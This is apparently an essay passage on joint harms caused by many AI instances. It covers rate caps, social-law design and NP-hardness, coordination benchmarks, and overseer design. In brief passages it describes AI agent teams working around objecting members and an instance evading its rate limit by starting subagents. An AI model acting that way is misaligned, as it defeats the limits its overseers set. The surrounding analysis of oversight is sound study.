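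Developers already address some of their rules to people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) apply to people who use its models, and users who break or circumvent the policies can lose access. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, said that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk.

The company still has to give its instances a rule they can follow, and it has the same options as before. An equal cap would be simple but wasteful, and permits would waste less but cost more to run. A company that fears a large penalty might set the cap at 20 to be safe, and lose half of the harmless requests. But this prohibition gives the people best able to write the rule a reason to write a good one.

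It also works only if the population belongs to one operator, or to a few. Suppose five companies run 200 instances each. Each company sends 10,000 requests, and any one of them could have saved the server by sending none, so all five broke the rule. With 20 companies running 50 instances each, a company that sent nothing would have reduced the total only to 47,500, which would still have brought down the server. So none of the 20 caused the failure on the ordinary test. The problem of many hands now arises among companies instead of instances, and each company needs its own quota, such as 2,000 requests.

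Großmann makes a similar point about AI in general. Even if a developer makes a whole collective of AI systems behave well, the results can be bad once the collective interacts with other people and institutions.

### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main document on how its models should behave, generally favors cultivating good values and judgment over setting fixed rules. It says rules make most sense in certain circumstances, such as when mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does, or when individual judgment may not be robust enough.

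Joint harms often meet the second condition. However good an instance's judgment, it can't take into account 999 others it doesn't know about. This is a better argument for a rule than any doubt about the instance's values, and it applies even to a perfectly conscientious instance.

Askell and colleagues note in the constitution that copies behave alike, and that a mistake one makes consistently can multiply across all of them. They also suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send it a particular message, and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. This is close to asking what would happen if every copy did the same, but it works for risks that add up across conversations, such as a small chance of helping a murderer. An instance cannot learn from it how many others are using the same server at the same moment.

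The absolute prohibitions, which Askell and colleagues call hard constraints, have nearly the same structure as Nozick's. They restrict Claude's own actions rather than setting goals for it to promote. For instance, Claude must never help anyone attack people with biological weapons, but the constraint does not require it to prevent other people's attacks. This structure has the advantage that Claude can always satisfy every constraint at once by refusing to act.

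The constraints apply to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it is doing the forbidden thing. They cover attacks on critical infrastructure, which might include a flood-warning server. But the 1,000 instances would not have broken that constraint, because none of them had any reason to think it was attacking anything. Their conduct would fall under Claude's general judgment instead, and the instances lacked the one fact they needed to exercise it.

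The constitution deals directly with one joint harm, the illegitimate seizure of power. In the past, seizing power required many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. Askell and colleagues worry that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They want Claude to see itself as one of the many hands such a plan would need, and to refuse.

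This is a ban on knowingly taking part, and it suits the election case much better than the server case. An official ordered to falsify an election result can usually recognise the wrong without knowing how many others have had similar orders, but an instance that sends 50 requests has no comparable sign that it is doing wrong.

But refusals by copies are a less dependable check than refusals by people. Suppose a plot needs at least 950 of 1,000 soldiers to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. About 100 will refuse, so the plot is almost certain to fail. If 1,000 copies of a model replace the soldiers and all make the same choice, with the same 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none refuses. To protect people as well as the soldiers do, the model would have to refuse almost every time. A few copies that refuse on their own may achieve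 little, since teams of AI agents sometimes work around members that object.

The constitution covers ordinary teamwork much less. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticizes it for not really covering how agents and models communicate with one another.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the document still relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm, one of the Spec's five core values, means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

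"A model's actions" could mean the actions of one instance or of all its copies together. One instance sending 50 requests has no foreseeable bad consequences, but the copies together send 50,000, and anyone who knows that total can easily foresee the consequence. The second reading would cover many more joint harms, though usually only the company or OpenAI would know enough to apply it.

Mowshowitz also notes a new provision that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. If an instance limited to 60 requests a minute starts 999 subagents so that it can send the server 50,000, it has evaded its limit, although none of the subagents exceeds theirs. The provision covers that case, but not 1,000 instances that different clients started for their own reasons, because nobody was trying to evade a limit.

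Another change seems to go the other way. Users could not previously override the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. Mowshowitz reports that they now can, and regrets this, though it may make little practical difference. A user who wants data quickly might be willing to ignore a side effect such as an overloaded server, but the people who need the flood warnings are not users of the model and have no say.

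### Would it forbid almost everything?

The most ambitious rule would forbid an instance to contribute to any joint harm, but this would forbid almost everything. An instance uses electricity, some of which comes from burning gas. If it books a popular flight, it may lengthen a queue at the airport, and if it recommends a quiet village to enough tourists, the village will become noisy. Refusing to act may not help either, because if omissions count as contributions, an instance that declines to pass on a flood warning can be one of the causes of a drowning. An agent might therefore have no way to comply with this rule, which would then lack one of the main advantages of a prohibition, that an agent can always comply with it.

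Restricting the rule to acts would solve the last problem, because the instance could always comply by doing nothing. But a rule that an agent can obey only by doing nothing is no use to a developer. Restricting the rule to harms that the agent knows about isn't enough, since everybody knows about the harm from power stations. Kutz's principle suggests limiting the rule to joint projects, but the instances were working for separate clients, so it would no longer apply to the server.

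One could instead tell each instance to weigh its contribution against the good it is doing. Suppose a server failure costs £1 million and an instance's 50 requests are worth £5 to its client. If the instance has no idea what the others are sending, its 1 in 1,200 chance of making the difference has an expected cost of about £830, so it should hold back. But if it learns that the others are sending 49,950 requests, it knows that its own make no difference, so by the same weighing it should go ahead. The method therefore fails when the instance is most certain that the server is about to fail, and it is also no longer a prohibition.

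Feinberg's approach gives the best reply. It replaces "do not contribute" with "do not take more than your share", which permits most ordinary conduct. An instance that sends 40 requests with 40 permits has contributed to the traffic but done nothing wrong. This also explains why most of us don't think a person who drives to work has broken a moral prohibition, while a factory that exceeds its emissions permit probably has.

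Most joint harms, however, have no permits. No one has decided how many tourists an AI may send to a village, and an instance could not work out its fair share without knowing how many other instances there were. Where no one has allocated shares, a developer can reasonably treat a contribution to a joint harm as one consideration among others. It can reserve outright bans for serious harms that it can name in advance and that participants can recognise they are taking part in. Some joint harms would then not be prohibited, but a ban that nobody could follow would not have prevented them.

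Quotas also help only with harms that depend on a total. The two instances exposed patients' diagnoses through acts that were each harmless alone, not by publishing too much. To prevent that harm, a rule has to forbid at least one of those acts, and someone has to choose which.

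## Designing rules that rule out forbidden combinations

A developer needs only one ban to stop two instances from jointly exposing patients' diagnoses, either on publishing the medical records or on publishing the list of residents. The necessary bans are much harder to identify when there are more agents and more dangerous combinations. Shi and Naumov (2025) treat the choice as a mathematical problem in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*.

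The model consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a list of prohibited outcomes. An outcome specifies one action for every agent, such as "both instances publish". A law is a set of banned actions, and all other actions are allowed. A law is *useful* if no prohibited outcome can occur while everyone obeys it. A useful law is *minimal* if lifting any one of its bans would allow a prohibited outcome.

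The idea of a useful law comes from Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with a different programmer. No single person could plan every robot's movements, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. If every programmer instead made their robot keep to the right, the robots would avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

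The simplest traffic law Shoham and Tennenholtz considered sends every robot round the same loop, at the same speed, through every square of a grid. The robots never collide, but on a 10-by-10 grid a robot needs 99 steps to reach the square just behind it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed a system of one-way lanes, with priority at junctions, for robots that can see their immediate neighbours. On a large grid with few robots, this system adds at most about twice the grid's width, in steps, to the time a journey would take with no other robots around.

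A law forbidding all movement would also prevent collisions, but it would not be useful by Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition, which requires that every agent can still reach its goals, whatever the others lawfully do. Shi and Naumov require only that a useful law prevent the prohibited outcomes, so even a ban on everything is useful by their definition. To protect the agents' freedom, they look for laws with as few bans as possible. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz had proposed much the same aim in *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), because an agent under fewer constraints can adapt more easily when its abilities or goals change.

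### Three factories and a river

Shi and Naumov's main example has three factories, A, B and C, beside a river. Each must dump its waste once in every three-day cycle. The river can absorb the waste of two factories in a day, so the fish die only if all three dump on the same day.

Each factory has three days to choose from, which makes 27 possible outcomes (3 × 3 × 3), and the fish die in three of them. The table shows what remains lawful under different sets of bans.

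| Banned actions | Lawful outcomes | Lawful outcomes that kill the fish |
|---|---|---|
| A on days 1 and 2, B on days 2 and 3, C on days 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A on day 1, B on day 2, C on day 3 | 8 | 0 |
| A on day 1 | 18 | 2 |
| None | 27 | 3 |

The law with six bans gives each factory a day to itself. It is useful but far stricter than necessary, because two factories can safely share a day. The law with three bans stops one factory from dumping each day, which is enough to save the fish. It is minimal, since lifting A's ban on day 1, for instance, would let all three dump that day, but it still permits only eight of the 24 harmless outcomes.

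The law with one ban is not useful, because all three factories can still lawfully dump on day 2 or day 3. But it is *gap-free*, meaning at least one factory is responsible whenever the fish die. Shi and Naumov recognise two kinds of responsibility. An agent is legally responsible if it broke the law. When nobody broke the law, an agent is counterfactually responsible if it had a lawful action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others lawfully did.

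Suppose A may not dump on day 1, and the fish die anyway:

- If they die on day 1, A is responsible, because it broke the law.
- If they die on day 2, B and C are both responsible. Either could have dumped on day 1 instead, knowing that A was not allowed to join them.
- If they die on day 3, B and C are responsible for the same reason.

Factory A is not responsible for deaths on day 2 or day 3. It could lawfully dump only on those two days, and on either day the other factories might have dumped too.

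With no bans, nobody would be responsible. Whichever day a factory chose, the other two might choose the same day, so no factory could guarantee that the fish would live. The law with one ban is therefore also minimal, meaning that it stops being gap-free if the authorities lift that ban.

Counting bans doesn't measure how fairly they are distributed. There are 27 laws that ban one factory on each day, and each has three bans and saves the fish. Three of these laws ban the same factory on all three days, which leaves it nowhere to put its waste. Shi and Naumov's criterion ranks these three equal to the rest, although they fail Shoham and Tennenholtz's test because one factory can no longer operate. Shi and Naumov point out that a designer can give some bans more weight than others. That would help if day 1 mattered more to factory A than to factory B, but adding up separate weights can't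 reflect that losing a third day is much worse than losing the first.

### Finding the smallest law

A useful law must ban at least one action from every prohibited outcome. If A1 stands for A dumping on day 1, and so on, the three prohibited outcomes are these sets of actions:

- {A1, B1, C1}
- {A2, B2, C2}
- {A3, B3, C3}

Finding the smallest useful law means finding the smallest collection of actions that includes at least one from each set. Computer scientists call this the *hitting-set problem*. It is easy here because no two sets share an action, so the smallest law bans exactly three actions, one from each set.

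When forbidden combinations share an action, a single ban on that action prevents all of them. Suppose ten AI instances each hold medical records from a different hospital, and an eleventh holds the list of residents. Publishing the list together with any of the hospital files exposes diagnoses. A ban on publishing the list prevents this, but so do ten bans, one on each hospital's file. Both laws are minimal, because lifting any ban from either would allow diagnoses to be exposed. A designer who starts from a strict law and lifts unnecessary bans one at a time could end up with either.

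The law with one ban isn't necessarily better. If the list of residents is worth more to the public than all ten hospital files together, the developer should ban the files. Once somebody has decided how much the public loses from each ban, the developer can calculate which law has the smallest total loss.

Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest useful law is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for finding it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for every problem in NP or proved that none exists.

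It is no longer safe to explain NP-hardness, as people often do, by saying that the time needed grows exponentially. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a standard NP-hard problem in less than exponential time, though still not in polynomial time, which is the technical standard for "fast". The discovery gives designers of laws no practical help so far. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

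For small problems, trying every possibility works well enough. The factories have nine actions between them, so there are only 512 possible laws, but with 40 actions there would be about a trillion. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that modern tools can solve or closely approximate many practical examples of such problems. Shoham and Tennenholtz, whose version of the problem is similarly hard, point out that a designer needs to find a law only once, before the agents start work, and so can spend time on it.

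A designer can also settle for a law that is reasonably small. One simple method picks a prohibited outcome that the law does not yet prevent, bans every action in it, and repeats until the law prevents all prohibited outcomes. The outcomes it picks have no actions in common, so any useful law needs at least one ban for each of them. The method adds at most one ban per agent for each outcome it picks. With n agents, its law therefore has at most n times as many bans as the smallest useful law.

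For three factories, the method can produce at most three times as many bans as necessary, and in this example it reaches that limit by banning all nine actions. This saves the fish by closing the factories. The designer can then lift bans as long as the law stays useful, and here always ends up with three. Checking whether a law is useful or has an unnecessary ban is fast.

For 1,000 instances, the guarantee allows a law up to 1,000 times larger than necessary, so it is of little use. Shi and Naumov prove that guaranteeing anything better in every case is also NP-hard. Their result originally depended on the unique games conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the conjecture holds, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. OpenAI has since published an AI-written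 proof of the conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*, so the result no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Nearly the same limit applies to finding the smallest gap-free law.

### When every agent has the same rules

In the factory example, each ban applies to a particular factory. But agents in Shi and Naumov's model may share an action, and a ban on a shared action applies to every agent who has it. Shi and Naumov regard this as a kind of fairness, but it can make a good law impossible.

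Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, as in matching pennies, and the outcomes where their choices match are prohibited. As sets of actions, these outcomes are {heads} and {tails}. A useful law must ban at least one action from each set, so it has to ban both heads and tails, which leaves the agents no permitted action.

A gap-free law doesn't help either. Shi and Naumov prove that if an action leads to a prohibited outcome when everyone takes it, no law that permits the action can make it safe. An agent that chooses heads can't be sure the other won't do the same, because the law permits both agents the same actions. The only gap-free law for this game is therefore the one that bans everything.

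The drivers in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment have the same problem. If the prohibited outcomes are those in which all 50 drivers take the same road, then any law that permits a road permits everyone to take it. The flood-warning server is different, because 1,000 instances can each send 40 requests without overloading it. A common rule works only if there is something that every agent can safely do at once.

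Shi and Naumov think such cases are uncommon because agents can usually fall back on a default action that avoids the harm. This is often true, but the default is usually to wait or refuse, and somebody has to do the work eventually.

Copies of an AI model are especially vulnerable because they tend to make the same choice even when the rules let them choose differently, as on the two roads.

Shi and Naumov's remedy is to treat "the first agent chooses heads" and "the second agent chooses heads" as different actions. A law can then ban heads for the first agent and tails for the second, so the only outcome left is harmless. They compare this to traffic lights, which stop cars travelling north and south while others cross from east to west.

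The developer can still give every copy the same instructions, as long as the copies differ in something the instructions mention, such as a serial number. If 1,000 copies each picked a random number from one to a million, there would be about a 39% chance that at least two picked the same one, so it is simpler for whoever starts the copies to number them.

Agents can also take turns. If the second agent can see what the first chose, both can follow the rule "choose the opposite of what you see, or heads if you see nothing". Shoham and Tennenholtz considered numbering their robots and letting each move only in its own time slot, but disliked the delays. With 100 robots, each would stand still 99% of the time, and adding another robot would mean changing the schedule.

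### Five copies at a table

Researchers have tested these remedies on AI agents using the *dining philosophers*, a puzzle from computer science. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left, no forks are left on the table and nobody can eat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, had five copies of the same model play the philosophers. When all five acted at the same time, they got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random got stuck in only 13%. The researchers then tried several changes with Gemini, the model that had done worst:

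| Change | Runs that got stuck | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.56 |
| Agents sometimes wait before picking up a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered agents start with the right fork, odd-numbered with the left | 0% | 0.73 |

The rule based on numbers worked best. Like the laws Shi and Naumov recommend, it permits different actions for different agents, and it took only one extra paragraph of instructions. Waiting at random also kept the agents from getting stuck, but they ate much less, presumably because they spent more time waiting. One round of messages was not enough for the copies to settle who would do what. Each 0% result comes from only 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

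Having the agents act in turn removes the symmetry between them, and it prevented agents running on GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick from getting stuck. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, mostly because they kept waiting until time ran out instead of using their turns.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), by the same researchers, tested newer models. Five copies taking turns in random order got stuck in 10% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and 53% with GPT-5.4. Copies of Mistral-Small 24B got stuck in only 17% of runs, but they never ate. They still earned a higher average score than copies of GPT-5.4 because the scoring gave a large bonus for not getting stuck. A developer who judged a law only by the harm it prevented could similarly overrate one that kept agents from getting anything done.

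### What the model leaves out

Shi and Naumov's method requires the designer to know the prohibited outcomes in advance. This is realistic for factories on a river, but less so for two instances publishing data for different clients. The developer would have to foresee that someone could match the two files. Similar combinations may involve data the developer has never seen, and the method doesn't prevent outcomes that the designer hasn't specified.

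The list of prohibited outcomes can also be far too long to write down. If *n* agents have *m* actions each, there are *m*ⁿ possible outcomes. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million. If 1,000 instances each decide only whether to send their requests or wait, the number of outcomes has 302 digits. Shi and Naumov's algorithms are fast relative to the length of the list, so they can still be impractical when the list is very long.

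Many dangers can be described much more briefly than by listing every forbidden combination. For the flood-warning server, "more than 40,000 requests in total" covers every prohibited outcome, and a developer can divide that total by the number of agents to set a cap for each. The method is therefore most promising for a handful of agents with distinct roles, where the dangerous combinations are few and irregular. For a large population of identical instances, a quota is usually easier.

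Everyone in the model also acts once and at the same time, whereas real factories can watch one another. Under the law with three bans, C may never dump on day 3. But if A has already dumped on day 2, C can no longer do any harm by waiting until day 3, so a law that took account of earlier days could allow C to wait. Shi and Naumov acknowledge that other researchers have modelled such complex systems, though finding a law can then be much harder still.

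Finally, the model leaves out incentives. Suppose day 1 is the cheapest day for A to dump, but the law forbids A to dump then. If B and C each choose at random between their two lawful days, both will dump on day 1 only a quarter of the time, so A can break the law without killing any fish three times out of four. The authority therefore needs to monitor what the factories do, because it would miss most of the offences if it investigated only when fish died.

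Tennenholtz (1998) notes that the theory of social laws assumes agents will obey them, and that agents with different designers may have no good reason to obey some laws. This problem is much more serious in a market where agents work for competing owners than in a company that runs all the instances itself, since the company can block banned actions from outside.

### Preventing the harm or having someone answer for it

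Whether a gap-free law is good enough depends on what the designer wants. Shi and Naumov argue for it mainly because it is flexible. The law with one ban permits 16 harmless outcomes, twice as many as the law with three. If the factories can talk, they can agree on a different plan for each cycle as their production changes. If the talks fail, B or C can still save the fish by dumping on day 1.

But someone has to take that precaution. If all three factories choose at random among their lawful days, the fish have a 1 in 9 chance of dying under the law with one ban, the same as under no law at all. In that case the ban restricts A and identifies someone to blame without making the fish any safer.

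The medical example is worse because both instances are counterfactually responsible even without bans. By Shi and Naumov's definition, having no law is therefore already gap-free, and it stays gap-free while the diagnoses circulate on the internet. Since neither instance knew about the other, holding them responsible would probably achieve little. A serious, irreversible harm calls for a useful law, even one that forbids many harmless things. A gap-free law makes more sense when the harm is tolerable once or twice and the responsible agents know their position and have something to lose.

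The number of responsible agents may also matter. Under the law with one ban, suppose B and C each take the precaution of dumping on day 1 in 90% of cycles, and otherwise choose at random between the other two days. The fish then die in 0.25% of cycles. But each factory may relax, as bystanders and inspectors do, because the other can also save the fish. If each takes the precaution in only 60% of cycles, the fish die in 4% of them. If each always leaves the precaution to the other, so that neither dumps on day 1, the fish die in 25% of cycles, more than twice as often as with no law and everyone choosing at random.

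Now suppose the authorities also ban B from dumping on day 1. C is then the only factory that can save the fish by itself, and if it takes the precaution in 90% of cycles, the fish die in 2.5% of cycles. This is worse than having two careful factories but better than having two that rely on each other. By Shi and Naumov's criterion, the ban on B is superfluous because the law is gap-free without it. The ban's advantage is that C can't assume B will protect the fish.

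## Giving someone the duty to prevent joint harm

Banning factory B from dumping on day 1 makes C certain that nobody else will save the fish. A more direct method is to assign someone in advance to prevent the harm, which Thompson proposes as "prospective design responsibility".

When investigators blame an organisation's structure for a disaster, the problem of many hands returns, because the structure is usually the work of many people over many years. Those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those who had the power may not have known. The proposal addresses this by naming an overseer in advance, who has both the knowledge and the power. The overseer is responsible for watching how the organisation works and for changing it, or recommending changes, when they find a defect, but not for every mistake that other people make.

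Thompson wants to give this duty to new offices with no task except oversight, rather than add it to an existing manager's job. A ferry manager who must also keep the ships on time has a reason to overlook a practice that saves ten minutes. Thompson also wants the overseers to be independent and well informed. If nobody can put them under pressure and they know the organisation well, they can't use the familiar excuses that they had no choice or didn't know.

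It is hard for an overseer to be both independent and well informed. Much of what an overseer needs to know comes from years spent inside the organisation and from friends who still work there, whom the overseer may have to criticise. An AI overseer could have a similar problem. If it were a copy of the model the team runs on, it would understand the team's work easily but would probably share the team's blind spots.

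### Three failures and their overseers

Thompson applies the proposal to three disasters, beginning with the attacks of 11 September 2001. A co-chair of the commission that investigated them later said it had refused to blame individuals because a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson attributes this to the commission's political make-up, which left it less independent than it needed to be.

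The 9/11 Commission's refusal to blame individuals made it harder to decide what to reform. Richard Clarke, a White House adviser on terrorism, had regular access to President Clinton but less to President Bush, and he accused the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, of not taking the threat seriously. If Rice was negligent, replacing her with someone better might have been enough. If the problem was that Clarke's office had lost its access to the president, it would have remained under her successor. To distinguish these explanations, one has to know who made which decisions. The commission instead emphasised a "failure of imagination", which no particular official is responsible for fixing.

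The 9/11 Commission did recommend a National Intelligence Director personally responsible for coordinating the intelligence agencies, which is close to what Thompson proposes. But the Director never received enough authority over budgets and staff to do the job.

The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had more independent and more expert members. It found that when the rig exploded, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. Several agencies oversaw drilling, but none had overall authority. The main regulator had to both encourage drilling and make it safe, so the government later split it into three agencies. The split removes the conflict between those two tasks, but the people who know most about drilling still tend to come from the industry.

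Thompson would therefore add a citizens' advisory council alongside the regulator. Thompson's earlier article cites a federal panel's design, which gives each council 10 to 20 members, including people who live near the site, and professional staff supplied by the government. The residents would know less than the regulators but have more reason to ask what happens if something goes wrong.

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, the agencies that rated the safety of investments gave top marks to some very risky ones. Banks paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency. Rating such investments brought in nearly half the revenue of one agency, Moody's, in the year before the collapse. An overseer who checked every rating would duplicate the agencies' work and would need an overseer too, and so on without end. Thompson prefers a proposal for an independent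 board that would choose which agency rated each new investment, based on the agencies' past performance. Banks would still pay for the ratings but could no longer choose the agency. The board would have a different task from the agencies, so it would not duplicate their work.

Thompson's cases support his diagnosis of the problem better than his remedy. The Senate approved the ratings board, but the final law left it out. Alaska got a citizens' council after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but Congress did not extend the model to other regions, and Thompson gives no evidence of what the Alaskan council prevented. The experiments on AI teams provide more direct evidence, because appointing a single safety lead helped and making every coder responsible did not.

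### Which decisions the overseer should control

The Intelligence Director had a duty but not the power to carry it out. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) work out mathematically who should control which decisions so that someone always has that power.

Their first example has three lakes, A, B and C, and three factories. Factory F1 can dump its waste in lake A or B, F2 in B or C, and F3 in C or A. The fish in a lake die if two factories dump there. The factories act in order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. Fish die in six of the eight possible outcomes.

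Suppose F1 chooses A, F2 chooses B and F3 chooses A. F3 could have used lake C, so F3 is counterfactually responsible. But if F1 chooses A and F2 chooses C, F3 will kill fish whichever lake it uses. Neither F1 nor F2 could have guaranteed that the fish would live, because that also depended on F3. So nobody is counterfactually responsible, and there is a responsibility gap.

Putting F1 and F2 under one company still leaves a gap in responsibility. The company could use lakes A and B, but F3 might then dump in A as well, so the company cannot be sure of preventing the harm. Even if it dumped both loads in B on purpose, nobody would be counterfactually responsible for the dead fish. Mohsen and Naumov mention an alternative test, under which an agent is responsible if its act removed the last chance of avoiding the harm. The company is responsible under that test.

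If one company controls F2 and F3 instead, the gap disappears. Whichever lake F1 uses, the company can send its two loads to the other two lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Both mergers put two factories under one company, but only this one lets the company respond to what the remaining factory has done.

### More than one agent who could stop it

A single overseer can still make a mistake, so Mohsen and Naumov define *k-oversight* to mean that at least *k* agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome. A mechanism with no responsibility gap has one-oversight, and a gap-free law also provides it. Two-oversight requires two agents who each had a chance to prevent the harm and did not take it.

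Their second example adds three factories to the first three. F4 has the same choice of lakes as F1, F5 the same as F2, and F6 the same as F3. Four factories can now dump in each lake, and its fish die only if all four do. One company owns all six factories and uses AI agents to run them. The table shows how many agents are responsible if fish die. The first three arrangements are Mohsen and Naumov's, and the same reasoning gives the result for the last.

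| Who controls the factories | Agents responsible |
|---|---|
| One agent controls all six | 1 |
| Three agents control F1 and F4, F2 and F5, and F3 and F6 | 2 |
| Two agents control F1 to F3 and F4 to F6 | 2 |
| Four agents control F1 to F3, F4, F5 and F6 | 3 |

If there are two agents, the one that controls F1 to F3 can send one load to each lake. Only two of the other three factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can then receive more than three loads. The agent that controls F4 to F6 can save the fish in the same way. Either agent can therefore protect all three lakes whatever the other does, so fish die only if both fail to do this.

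Mohsen and Naumov prove that if *k*-oversight is possible, *k* agents are enough to provide it. The proof works by counting the separate slips the harm requires, and here there are three. The first three factories must fail to spread their waste evenly, which leaves two loads in one lake. Then both of the remaining factories that can reach that lake must dump there. If a different agent controls each slip, all three agents are responsible.

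The last arrangement in the table needs a fourth agent only because nobody knows in advance which two of F4, F5 and F6 will be able to reach the overloaded lake. Three agents are enough if one always takes over the earlier of those two factories and another always takes over the later one. In the three-factory example, a single mistake can make the fish's death unavoidable, so no division of control can make two agents responsible.

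There is also a fast method for finding a suitable arrangement, whereas finding the smallest useful law is NP-hard. But the method is fast only relative to the size of a complete map of what could happen, which has more than a billion endings for 30 factories with two choices each.

### Protection or defect

Naumov had earlier treated the same feature as a defect. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) say that a procedure allows "diffusion of responsibility" if two or more agents can be counterfactually responsible for the same outcome. Unlike the psychologists' definition, this one concerns only what agents could have done, but Naumov and Tao expect this kind of diffusion to lead to the behaviour that Darley and Latané observed.

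Suppose Congress passes a bill to fund AI research, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure and each can blame the other.

This feature is difficult to design out. Naumov and Tao prove that if two agents act in turn, knowing what has happened so far, they can avoid it only if one of them is a dictator, who can force any outcome. With more agents, the others can influence who becomes the dictator, but someone must. For example, one official might choose which of two colleagues decides. A majority vote by secret ballot also avoids the problem, but only because no single voter can be sure of preventing anything, which leaves a responsibility gap instead.

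The order of decisions can determine how many agents are responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, in which Ann and at least one of the men must wear the same colour. If all three choose without consulting, nobody can guarantee this. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

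Mohsen and Naumov, who are guarding against an agent that makes errors or turns rogue, would presumably prefer Ann to choose first, because Charles can then make up for Bob's mistake. Naumov and Tao would prefer her to choose last, because nobody can then leave the job to somebody else. They want to prevent agents from excusing themselves by blaming one another.

Whether one overseer or two is safer depends on how much less careful people or AI agents become when they share the duty. If a sole overseer would fail 10% of the time, two who fail independently are safer as long as each fails less than about 32% of the time. This generous margin favours Mohsen and Naumov's position, but it disappears if both overseers fail on the same occasions, as two copies of one model might.

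All these definitions count the agents who could have prevented a harm, regardless of whose job it was. A designer can also get some of both advantages by making prevention one agent's job even when several could do it. For example, a company could let several agents halt a release but make one of them answerable for checking it. The others would be a backup, and the named agent could not claim to have thought that checking was someone else's task.

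### Blame without control

Naming an overseer also gives everyone else somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) describes how this happens to people who operate automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, an operator who had little control over the system can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation.

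In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane slowed so much that the computer rejected the sensor readings as implausible and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became plausible again and the warning came back.

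News reports concentrated on the pilots. But the manufacturer, Airbus, already knew that ice could block the sensors, and the replacement programme had not yet reached this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated controls, so they had little practice at flying manually.

The pattern was similar in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, while the driver faced possible charges.

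Elish argues that designers, managers and regulators also had control but escaped most of the blame, though she does not claim that such operators did nothing wrong. In her counterexample, the Therac-25, the manufacturer took the blame because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiry. The people most at risk of being blamed are those who know enough to seem in charge but not enough to act well, and a human overseer of AI agents could easily be one of them.

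These accidents also expose a weakness in *k*-oversight. For several minutes, the pilots could have saved the plane by lowering the nose and keeping it down. They therefore count as counterfactually responsible, because the test requires only that a suitable action was available, not that a frightened or badly trained person was likely to find it. A company could achieve two-oversight by having two people watch a screen, even if both were too bored to pay attention.

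It can also be unfair to hold overseers responsible while protecting them from their own mistakes. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose overseer cannot select the most dangerous controls. This restriction could prevent crashes, but it also leaves the overseer with less control and, in an extreme case, no role except as a scapegoat.

### What an overseer can realistically do

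Nobody could check everything that a large population of AI instances does. If 1,000 instances together send a server 50,000 requests a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 25,000 people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the overseer do most of the work before the AI acts. The overseer sets the AI's aims, its limits and when it must ask for help, then inspects the results and revises the instructions.

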